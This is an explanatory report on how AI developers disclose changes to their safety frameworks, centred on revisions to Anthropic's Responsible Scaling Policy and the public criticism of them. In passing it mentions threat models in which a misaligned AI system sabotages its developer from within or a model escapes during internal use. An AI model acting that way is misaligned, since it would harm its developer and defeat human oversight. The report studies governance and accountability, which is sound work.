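# How AI developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks

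## What developers publish when they change a safety framework

A safety framework is a public document that describes how an AI developer will check its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve developers that have one. All twelve say in their frameworks that they expect to revise them. How openly a developer discloses a revision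 is separate from whether the revision is wise, since a developer can fully disclose that it has weakened a promise.

The frameworks differ a good deal, but most have the same basic structure. The developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do serious damage without new precautions, and promises to test its models against them. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer promises to tighten both the security of the model's weights (the trained numbers that a thief could copy) and the limits on its use. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison also include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

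Many of these documents trace back to the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The commitments are voluntary, and some companies missed the deadline. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

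In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, companies said they expected their approaches to evolve and promised, when that happened, to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". The passage does not require them to keep the old version online, mark the altered words, or publish a change before it takes effect.

### Who amends a framework

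Developers write and amend their own safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and OpenAI also calls its framework a "living document". Developers now revise their frameworks often. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was reworking its framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

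The main check on changes to the voluntary parts of a framework is whatever rule the developer has set for itself. In its comparison, METR quotes those rules as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | Who decides on a change | Promise about publication in METR's extract |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose; the board approves, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | New text public before the change takes effect, with the differences in a changelog |
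| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before adoption | Public on adoption, "where appropriate" |
| xAI | No one named | The company "intend[s] to publish updates" |
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends; the usual decision process follows | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | None |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | A governance board proposes; the executive leadership committee approves | None |
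| Magic (a coding start-up) | The board approves changes to thresholds and benchmarks, with advice from outside experts | None |

Developers can also change these disclosure rules. The Anthropic row comes from version 2.2 of the RSP. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the company promises to share a new text "prior to or on its effective date". Outsiders may therefore no longer get the warning they could expect under the earlier wording, though the difference may have had no practical effect so far.

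### Five questions about a change

A reader who hears that a safety framework has been revised may want to know whether the text really changed, what changed, why, who approved the change, and whether the public could read the new text before it took effect. These questions are worth separating because a developer can answer one fully without answering the others. Timing, which is easy to overlook, determines whether criticism can still affect the outcome and whether the developer has already acted under rules that nobody outside had seen.

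The most basic disclosure is a version number and a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) carries the heading "Version 2. Last updated: 15th April, 2025". A reader can see from this that an earlier version existed and when the current one replaced it, but not what changed. A "last updated" date records only when the document changed. To establish the timing, a reader also needs the publication date and the effective date, which is when the company began to follow the new version.

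A version history is a public list of a document's versions and their dates, ideally with the text of each version. Anthropic keeps one on its policy page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. Readers can find every change between versions by comparing the texts, but if the list gives only version numbers and dates, they can learn only how often the developer revised the document. Outsiders can also keep a version history. METR's *Published company policies* holds the same nine versions of the RSP, so the texts would still be available if the originals disappeared. A version history alone doesn't give the reasons for changes or name the people behind them.

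A changelog is the developer's own summary of what changed between versions. It is the quickest thing to read, and a good one also covers the reasons for the changes and their approval. However, the developer chooses what to include, and the level of detail can vary widely even within one changelog. In the changelog at the back of its policy, Anthropic wrote eleven headed paragraphs for version 2.0 (October 2024), many with reasons, covering what it considered "the most notable changes". For version 3.0 (February 2026), which it called a comprehensive rewrite, it wrote two sentences, one of which was a link to an explanation elsewhere.

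A redline is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion against the previous version. If the developer makes it properly, it shows all the changes, not just the ones the developer selects. A diff is a similar comparison of two texts, usually made by software, that shows what was added, removed or altered. A developer usually issues a redline along with the new version, while anyone who has both texts can run a diff.

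Redlines and page-monitoring logs don't separate important changes from trivial ones. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors policy pages, logged a change on 5 September 2026 to an OpenAI page about AI governance. The change removed a "Loading…" indicator and added a note about video playback. Redlines are also much less useful when a developer rewrites a document completely, because the marks then cover nearly everything. Anthropic's page provides redlines for five of its eight revisions. A complete rewrite may be why it has none for version 3.0, but that doesn't explain why it has none for version 2.1, which the company described as minor updates. METR (2025) published a revision of its own example framework as a marked comparison with the earlier version, and the example includes a section for a changelog.

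A rationale is the reason a developer gives publicly for a change. It may appear in the changelog or in a separate announcement, such as the post in which Anthropic (2026) set out "some of the thinking behind the changes" in version 3.0. Outsiders can seldom establish that the stated reason was the real one, but they can still argue with it. For example, if a developer says it dropped a test because no competent tester was available, a competent tester can dispute that.

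### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary developer has this commitment in version 1.3 of its framework:

> We will not release a new model until an outside organisation has finished testing whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

In version 1.4 the developer adds one qualifying phrase. A redline, with the insertion in bold, looks like this:

> Before we release a new model, an outside organisation will**, where practicable,** test whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. We will not release the model until that test is complete.

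The redline shows exactly which words are new and that an unconditional promise has become conditional. It does not show why the promise changed or who will decide what is practicable. The second sentence is unmarked, but its effect has also changed. In version 1.3 it barred the release of an untested model. In version 1.4, if the developer decides that a test is impracticable, the sentence no longer prevents release because there is no test to wait for. A redline marks only altered words, so readers have to work out how those changes affect the surrounding text.

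Here is the same change as a full changelog entry:

> Version 1.4, effective 1 June, changes Section 3 on outside testing. Until now we promised an outside test for biological-weapons risk before every release. We now promise one only where practicable, and we decide when that is, so we may release a model that no outsider has tested. We made this change because only two organisations can run the test and both have long waiting lists. Our board approved the change on 10 May, and we published the new text on 15 May.

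This entry answers all five questions in well under a hundred words and states the consequence, which readers of the redline had to work out for themselves. But readers have to trust the developer's account, and the waiting lists may be shorter than the entry suggests. More seriously, the developer could also have deleted a sentence in section 5 without mentioning it, and the entry would look just as frank. Only the redline, or a diff of the two versions, would expose the omission, which is a good reason to want both the changelog and the redline.

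Now the short entry:

> **Version 1.4.** Minor clarifications.

A reader learns from this entry that the text changed and that the developer considers the change small. The word "clarifications" also implies that the old wording already meant what the new wording spells out. The developer may sincerely believe this, perhaps because the staff who wrote version 1.3 always took "where practicable" for granted. But nobody outside the company could have known that, and a reader of the short entry has no particular reason to check what changed. Someone who kept version 1.3 can find the phrase in seconds with a diff, but other readers can't trace the change.

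An unannounced edit is a change to a published text that the developer does not point out when making it. It gives readers even less information. In the example, the document would still carry the label "version 1.3" and its old date, with two more words in the first sentence. Many unannounced edits are surely corrections of typing errors, but a reader without an earlier copy cannot tell whether the developer fixed a comma or withdrew a promise, or even that the text has changed.

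The UK government has also published a thin change note. The update log on the landing page for its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records on 7 February 2025 that more organisations had signed, but doesn't name them. Readers can recover some of the names only because the original list of sixteen signatories and METR's later index are both still available to compare. 01.AI and Minimax appear only in the later one.

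### Why this matters for a voluntary promise

Unlike a customer with a contract, the public has no signed copy of a developer's voluntary promise and cannot go to court to enforce it. Rules in California and the European Union now require some developers to publish certain changes with an explanation, but developers have begun to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for a wider approach that includes practices beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic writes in its RSP that it will address legal requirements in separate documents where they go further than the RSP or differ from it.

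Employees, journalists, customers, researchers and governments have to press developers to keep promises that the law doesn't require, and they can hold a developer only to a text they can find and compare with earlier versions. If the imaginary developer releases a model in July that no outsider has tested, a critic who remembers version 1.3 might accuse it of breaking its word. The developer can reply that version 1.4 allows the release. The time to debate the change itself was May, before version 1.4 took effect, and whether anyone could have done so depends on what the developer published.

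Disclosing changes also matters in the longer term because lawmakers have borrowed from these frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A legislator who copies a company's practice needs to know which version is current and why the company replaced the previous one.

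Disclosing changes may achieve little if few people read the disclosures. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Seoul commitments, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. But a redline cuts the work of checking a revision from an evening with two long documents to a few minutes, so this inattention is partly a reason to improve disclosure.

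Vague commitments are a harder problem, because disclosing changes to them does not make them any clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments so loose that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score only 54%. If the imaginary developer had promised only to "consider" outside testing in version 1.3, the words "where practicable" would have changed nothing that anyone could check.

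## Anthropic's dropped promise to define ASL-4 first (October 2024)

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models and the precautions they need into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its models at the time in ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. It offered only a guess at how ASL-4 would be defined.

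This left a gap, because a company that trains an ASL-3 model without knowing what ASL-4 looks like could reach ASL-4 without noticing. Anthropic therefore promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each later level. The promise appears four times in the document, in slightly different words. The fullest version is in the list of ASL-3 containment measures, where Anthropic promised to develop "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" before it first trained an ASL-3 model. A warning-sign evaluation is a test that a model fails slightly before it becomes dangerous, which gives the developer time to stop.

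Anthropic also set a deadline of "before continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". If a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations partway through training, the company needed to have its ASL-4 evaluations ready before training continued. The same rule applied to ASL-4 models and ASL-5 evaluations.

### What version 2.0 did to the promise

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, and removed all four statements of the promise. The closest equivalent is a short section on a "follow-up capability assessment". The table compares the two texts and includes version 2.1, from March 2025, in which Anthropic changed the passage again.

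| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will define | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests for them | Capability thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, though perhaps not for every risk | Any further thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient |
| By when | Before training continues past the point where a model trips the ASL-3 tests | No date, but by implication before deploying a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards | While upgrading a model's safeguards |
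| Later levels | ASL-5 tests before training ASL-4 models, "and so forth" | No rule | The same review at each upgrade |

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised that before deploying any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would assess the model against the "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds. It would have to write those thresholds first, so the policy still implied a deadline for defining them. Version 2.0 therefore weakened the earlier promise to define ASL-4 without removing it entirely.

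The change still weakened the commitment considerably. It removed the warning-sign tests and the general rule for later levels, and it more or less moved the deadline from training to deployment. One clause also makes further training depend on the follow-up assessment, but a footnote elsewhere treats ASL-3 security as enough to continue training. Anthropic itself had explained in version 1.0 that training matters separately because someone could steal a sufficiently capable model, or the model could escape during internal use, even if nobody releases it.

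### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2024

Anthropic published an announcement of the new version, a changelog and a list of the places where it had fallen short of the old policy. None of the three mentions the promise to define ASL-4 first.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the revision as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It described this central commitment accurately, but gave readers no reason to suspect that Anthropic had dropped a more specific one.

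The changelog is much more detailed, and in it Anthropic openly described loosening some rules. It explained that a model's ability to replicate itself would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing. It also wrote that it had "removed the commitment" to protect ASL-2 models against scaled attacks and distillation attacks, which train a copy on the model's answers. These disclosures make it harder to explain the omission of the ASL-4 promise as a general practice of not mentioning withdrawn commitments.

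Two changelog entries come close to disclosing the change. In one, Anthropic said that "ASL" now referred only to safeguards, where it had previously referred to models as well. In the other, it said it had stopped relying on tests specified in advance and would instead argue, model by model, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. An attentive reader who already knew of the promise to write the ASL-4 tests early could have inferred that it no longer fitted, but a changelog is supposed to tell readers what changed without relying on their memory of the old version.

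In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but the changelog in that document covers only "the most notable changes". The commitment was new in that version, so Anthropic may have meant it to apply from the next revision onwards. Version 1.0 required only that updates be "noted and reflected in this document" before they took effect.

### The shortfalls that Anthropic reported

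On its policy page, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had not met "the full letter" of version 1.0:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous behaviour without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
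- In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It addressed the lateness by lengthening the interval from three months to six, reasoning that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

Relaxing a deadline after missing it doesn't look good, even though the miss was only three days. But Anthropic published the miss, the new interval and the reason together, so outsiders could argue with all of it. They did so in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online comparison of the two versions to which Anthropic staff replied. One commenter there pointed out that the old rule seemed to govern when evaluations finished, while the new one governs when they start. The commenter thought this reasonable, since nobody knows in advance how long thorough testing will take, but added that Anthropic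 couldn't then quite claim a full assessment every six months. Under version 2.0, testing should "ideally" end within about a month, so the gap between results could be seven months or more.

The list covers breaches, so it has a paragraph on a three-day delay but nothing on the deleted ASL-4 promise. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 in October 2024, so it had not breached that promise, and the deletion belonged in the changelog.

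### The changelog entry of March 2025

Anthropic eventually recorded the change at the back of version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to have the tests for each level ready by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the old approach would add needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

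Anthropic disclosed this change clearly and gave a reason that is partly convincing. A model might be close to a dangerous threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, so there would be no single "next level" to define. But this is only an argument for dropping the levels. Anthropic could still have promised to write warning-sign tests for the next threshold in each domain before training a model that might reach it.

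The phrase "not to maintain" suggests that Anthropic regarded the promise as still in force until March, five and a half months after the policy had stopped stating it. Anthropic may have seen the follow-up assessment in version 2.0 as the same promise in new words and decided only later to give it up, or it may have noticed the omission and corrected the record. Outsiders can't tell from the texts which happened.

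Anthropic disclosed less on its website than in the PDF. The policy page's summary of version 2.1 listed the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider them, but omitted the commitment that the new one replaced.

### How the omission surfaced

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI and politics, published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The article quoted the 2023 wording of the dropped promise and reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic was treating the new model as ASL-3.

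Anthropic first replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, under which ASLs describe increasingly strict safety measures, and to the old versions on the company's website. The reply establishes that Anthropic was no longer bound by the 2023 text, but not that it had told anyone so in October.

The redefinition of ASLs was also no reason to drop the promise. Anthropic had already explained in a footnote to version 1.0 that "ASL-N" was meant "to primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", and that calling a model "ASL-3" was a convenient shorthand. The redefinition removed that shorthand, but the promise still makes sense if "ASL-3 models" is replaced with "models that need ASL-3 safeguards".

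After the article appeared, Anthropic gave a better answer, which was that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who led a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, called the claim that ASL-4 was undefined "false" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He cited two thresholds, CBRN-4 (help for state weapons programmes) and AI R&D-4 (automating the work of a junior researcher), and said that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release.

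He was right about CBRN-4, which Anthropic had added in March and expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. AI R&D-4 is a poor example despite its number, because the policy required ASL-3 security for it and a written argument about the risks of misaligned models. AI R&D-5 was the threshold that required ASL-4 security. Anthropic had also left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 to "a future update". Whether that counts as failing to define ASL-4 depends on which 2023 wording one uses, since the short version, "define ASL-4", could well include safeguards, while the longer ones mention only capabilities and tests.

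Obsolete updated the article with Anthropic's answer and replied that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the current policy did not set out.

### The redline in the correction

Obsolete also corrected its account of the disclosure. Its amended article says that the version history page does not explicitly highlight the change, but that a redline linked there contains "discussion of these changes".

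That can't have been a redline of version 2.0, unless Anthropic has since taken one down. Anthropic's version history links no redline for version 2.0 or 2.1. The only redline it links from before 2026 is for version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote on security. The ASL-4 promise was already absent from version 2.1, so that redline doesn't show its removal.

The PDF most likely reproduces the whole policy, including the changelog at the back, and Obsolete was probably referring to the March 2025 entry there. That would explain the word "discussion", which doesn't fit marked-up text. A reader commenting under the Obsolete article also directed people to the bottom of version 2.1 or the version history inside version 2.2, which supports this explanation. If so, Anthropic disclosed the change in an ordinary changelog entry, and Obsolete found it, or was pointed to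 it, in a file labelled as a redline of something else.

A redline of version 2.0 would not have been enough to disclose that Anthropic had dropped the promise. If a revision changes only a few lines, a company can fairly say that a redline hides nothing, because every deleted word is public and dated. But version 2.0 was a complete rewrite, so the four deleted statements would have appeared among pages of other struck-out passages, and only someone already looking for the promise would have learned that it was gone. A change this important needs to be stated in plain words, which Anthropic did in March 2025 and should have done in October 2024.

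Obsolete proposed that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it accountable. This test wouldn't separate large changes from small ones, because Anthropic's board consults the Trust on every change, including edits to footnotes.

### Did Anthropic break the promise?

A commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had "technically" broken its promise. The company had called its ASL-3 protections "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for them. If the model was not definitely ASL-3, the deadline for defining ASL-4 may not have arrived.

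This defence is doubtful under the 2023 wording. Anthropic had tied the deadline to a model triggering the ASL-3 evaluations, not to a final verdict on the model, and it had deliberately designed those evaluations to trigger early. However, version 1.0 also let the company decide that a test had been overly conservative, write a new one and continue. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, so outsiders cannot know whether Claude Opus 4 would have triggered the old ones.

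It is also hard to say how much of the promise Anthropic kept in practice. The company had published thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards about seven weeks before the launch. According to Hubinger, it had also run evaluations against the next thresholds and described them in the report accompanying the model. The public can't check whether those evaluations existed before training passed the point the 2023 policy specified.

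Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't break the promise in May 2025, because it had withdrawn the promise in writing by the end of March. This was before the first model the promise might have covered, so anyone who had read version 2.1 to the last page could have objected before that model.

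## Anthropic's change to its security footnote eight days before a launch (May 2025)

Anthropic disclosed its next revision far better than it had the end of the ASL-4 promise. Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote, and Anthropic published a redline, a changelog entry and its reasons. The change still drew criticism because it relaxed a security standard eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

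### The footnote before and after

The footnote is part of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which deals with theft of a model's weights. To meet the standard, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. The policy lists the attackers this covers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". Footnote 11 narrows the term "internal employees". The table compares the footnote's wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

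| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promises to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access |
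| Promise of further work | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

Version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider only by access, although the phrase would ordinarily suggest skill. An engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude would presumably qualify even if she had no idea how to cover her tracks, while a former hacker on the sales team with no way to reach those servers would be a basic insider. The definition also includes people who have no access today but are entitled to request it.

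Version 2.1 put insiders out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The standard still covered an engineer who had a grudge or wanted to sell the weights. Version 2.2 put such engineers out of scope too. Version 2.1 covered only "most" insider risk, so it never guaranteed protection against every such person, but it listed no other exception. The change concerning states matters less, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising an insider.

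Anthropic still had checks on these employees. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report accompanying the launch, describes a "two-party control" for anyone who needs access to the weights. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. The footnote therefore changed what Anthropic had to be able to demonstrate, possibly without changing its defences.

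### What was known on 14 May

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic does not say when it made that decision, but the protections included more than 100 new security controls, so the work must have been well under way by mid-May.

Outsiders knew much less. Anthropic had acknowledged at the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch that its models might soon need ASL-3, so people who followed the company closely could expect it to use the standard at some point. But Version 2.2 still stated that all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, and it gave no indication that the company was about to apply the relaxed standard for the first time.

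Anthropic had also revised the policy 44 days earlier, when version 2.1 took effect, without changing the footnote. Either it changed its mind about insiders in those six weeks, or it had not yet looked closely at what the footnote required.

### What Anthropic published about the change

On its version page, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" and explained the change in two sentences. The footnote now excluded both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, whereas the earlier text had explicitly excluded only the narrower group. The page links to the redline and refers readers to the changelog for details.

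The changelog entry, on the last page of the policy, gives a reason for each of the two capability thresholds that call for ASL-3 security. At the first, CBRN-3, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. For the second threshold, AI R&D-4, Anthropic wrote that the main worry is the AI system sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

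This entry is good by the standards of the field. Anthropic explained what it changed and why it thought the change was safe, so readers can dispute its argument. But it didn't explain why it made the change in May, and it said only that a "relatively small number" of employees were capable of theft. In the launch report, Anthropic listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2 for the definition, without mentioning that the exclusion was eight days old.

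### Greenblatt's criticism

The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. He made the accusation in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread he had started on the Effective Altruism Forum the year before.

Greenblatt himself gave reasons to qualify the word "quietly." He thanked Anthropic for keeping a page that makes changes easy to see, linked to the redline, and wrote that most other companies had worse policies. The deleted text was easy to find, so the disagreement is about the timing of the change, how prominently Anthropic announced it, and whether "minor" was a fair description.

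Greenblatt doubted that it was. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that process model weights, so outsiders could not tell how many people the exclusion covered. He guessed that the phrase includes every employee who can work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. If so, the change might also weaken protection against attackers who were still in scope. Criminal groups often break in through a hacked employee's access, so a company that doesn't defend against its engineers may have trouble stopping someone who has taken over an engineer's account.

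He added that staff would find it harder to check the company's compliance. An employee can test a promise to protect model weights from insiders by asking how she would steal them. Once the policy excludes people with her access, finding a plausible way to do so no longer shows that Anthropic has fallen short of its promise.

Greenblatt was most concerned that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before 14 May. Under the RSP, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must act as though the model has passed that threshold and upgrade its security. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4. Greenblatt asked why the company would have changed the footnote if its controls already met the old version.

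This is only a suspicion, and he listed several ways in which Anthropic might have complied. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the revision, though he thought that would have been alarmingly late. The policy allows the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures that give the same assurance as the full standard. They share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but don't have to make it public, so outsiders could not tell a company that had used this provision from one that had broken the rule. A sentence in the changelog about whether Anthropic had complied with the old wording would have largely answered him.

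Anthropic's description of the change as "minor" was partly justified. The edit was short, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that model theft matters little for the biological risk that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. He strongly disagreed about AI R&D-4, where a stolen model could speed up a less careful developer's research. Even a revision with little effect on risk can determine whether a company meets its own standard in the month that standard first applies. Anthropic had also called version 2.1 minor, although it ended the ASL-4 promise, so readers could not rely on the label to tell which changes were worth reading.

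### Commitment or transparency

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, replied in Greenblatt's thread three days later with a partial defence. He argued that a company that doesn't understand a risk far in advance will learn more as the critical moment approaches, and may then reasonably conclude that a lower bar is enough. Even an unbiased company can therefore be expected to loosen its requirements late occasionally. He accepted that bias could produce the same pattern and that outsiders would struggle to tell which was the cause, but he took this as a reason to want something other than voluntary policies. He wrote that such policies are valuable "not for the commitments they provide but for the transparency they provide".

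If Cotton-Barratt is right about what these policies are for, version 2.2 did fairly well. By the day of the launch, the public text matched what the company thought about insiders, and keeping the old footnote would have misled people. On this view, advance notice hardly matters, because the public needs an accurate description rather than a chance to object.

Greenblatt answered that much of the point of a safety policy is that people can comment on it beforehand and push for a better one, which they can't do if the company changes it at the last minute. He proposed a norm, rather than an absolute ban, under which substantially weakening a policy just as it comes into use would be considered somewhat bad by default, especially without a satisfactory explanation. He noted that Anthropic hadn't explained the timing.

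Anthropic's own description of the RSP supports Greenblatt here. In the first sentence of version 2.2, Anthropic calls the policy "a public commitment", and a company that wants credit for a commitment can't easily argue that it was only describing its current thinking. The entry also omitted what changed Anthropic's mind in six weeks, which would be useful even for Cotton-Barratt's purposes because it would help readers understand how the company weighs risks.

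### Anthropic's explanation in November

Nobody from Anthropic replied in the forum thread. Staff discussed the footnote six months later, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was probably breaching its policy in another way. Habryka pointed out that Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a corporate espionage team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, could get access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to withstand attacks by corporate espionage teams.

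Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton then added in a short message that the May revision dealt with the concern. A second Anthropic employee, apparently Holden Karnofsky, also wrote that the revision put this threat out of scope. On this reading, people at a cloud provider can be "insiders", and those with enough access are sophisticated insiders.

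Habryka and everyone he had asked had taken "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee disputed this because he thought most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which far more people could have. The employee conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access and that, "even after asking around", he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote as it had.

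Neither of Habryka's figures comes from Anthropic, and the larger one may be much too high. Still, the exchange supports Greenblatt's complaint that outsiders could not judge the size of the exclusion. After half a year with the redline and the reasons, people who knew the policy well still disagreed about whether the exclusion covered anyone besides Anthropic's staff. A redline can show that "sophisticated" now has a definition, but not how many people meet it. The employee said he would press for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic published that version, a complete rewrite, in February 2026, so the wording stood for more than nine months.

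### How much notice would have been enough

Anthropic had promised to update the public version of the policy "before any changes take effect" but set no minimum notice period, so publishing an hour in advance would have kept the promise. The version page gives the date version 2.2 took effect but not the date Anthropic posted it, so readers can't tell how much notice they had.

In practice, outsiders had at least eight days to comment before the new footnote first mattered, at the launch on 22 May. That is enough time to read one rewritten footnote, but Greenblatt's criticism appeared nine days after the change took effect, and he had no way of knowing that a deadline was approaching. He also wrote that this kind of criticism takes him a lot of time and that he has other concerns about AI companies that he has never published. A notice period helps little if the few people able to comment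 don't know that they should set other work aside.

Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same thread that companies specify a period for public comment before a change, and thought even a short one could help. A two-week comment period, with a statement that the standard was about to come into use, would probably have given someone time to ask how many employees the exclusion covered and whether it extended to cloud providers. Getting a usable answer might have taken longer. Habryka sent Anthropic a draft of his argument one to two months before he published it, and the two sides still didn't agree on what an insider was. A month is a more realistic minimum for a technical change like this one.

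Anthropic could have given a month's notice without delaying the launch if it had included the footnote in version 2.1, which took effect 52 days before Opus 4 came out. If it recognised the problem only in May, giving a month's notice would have meant postponing the model, finding temporary measures that met the old standard, or launching while admitting that it fell short. The last option sounds worst for Anthropic, but it had done much the same in October 2024, when it reported that it had finished its evaluations three days late.

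## OpenAI's list of changes to its Preparedness Framework, and what critics found missing (April 2025)

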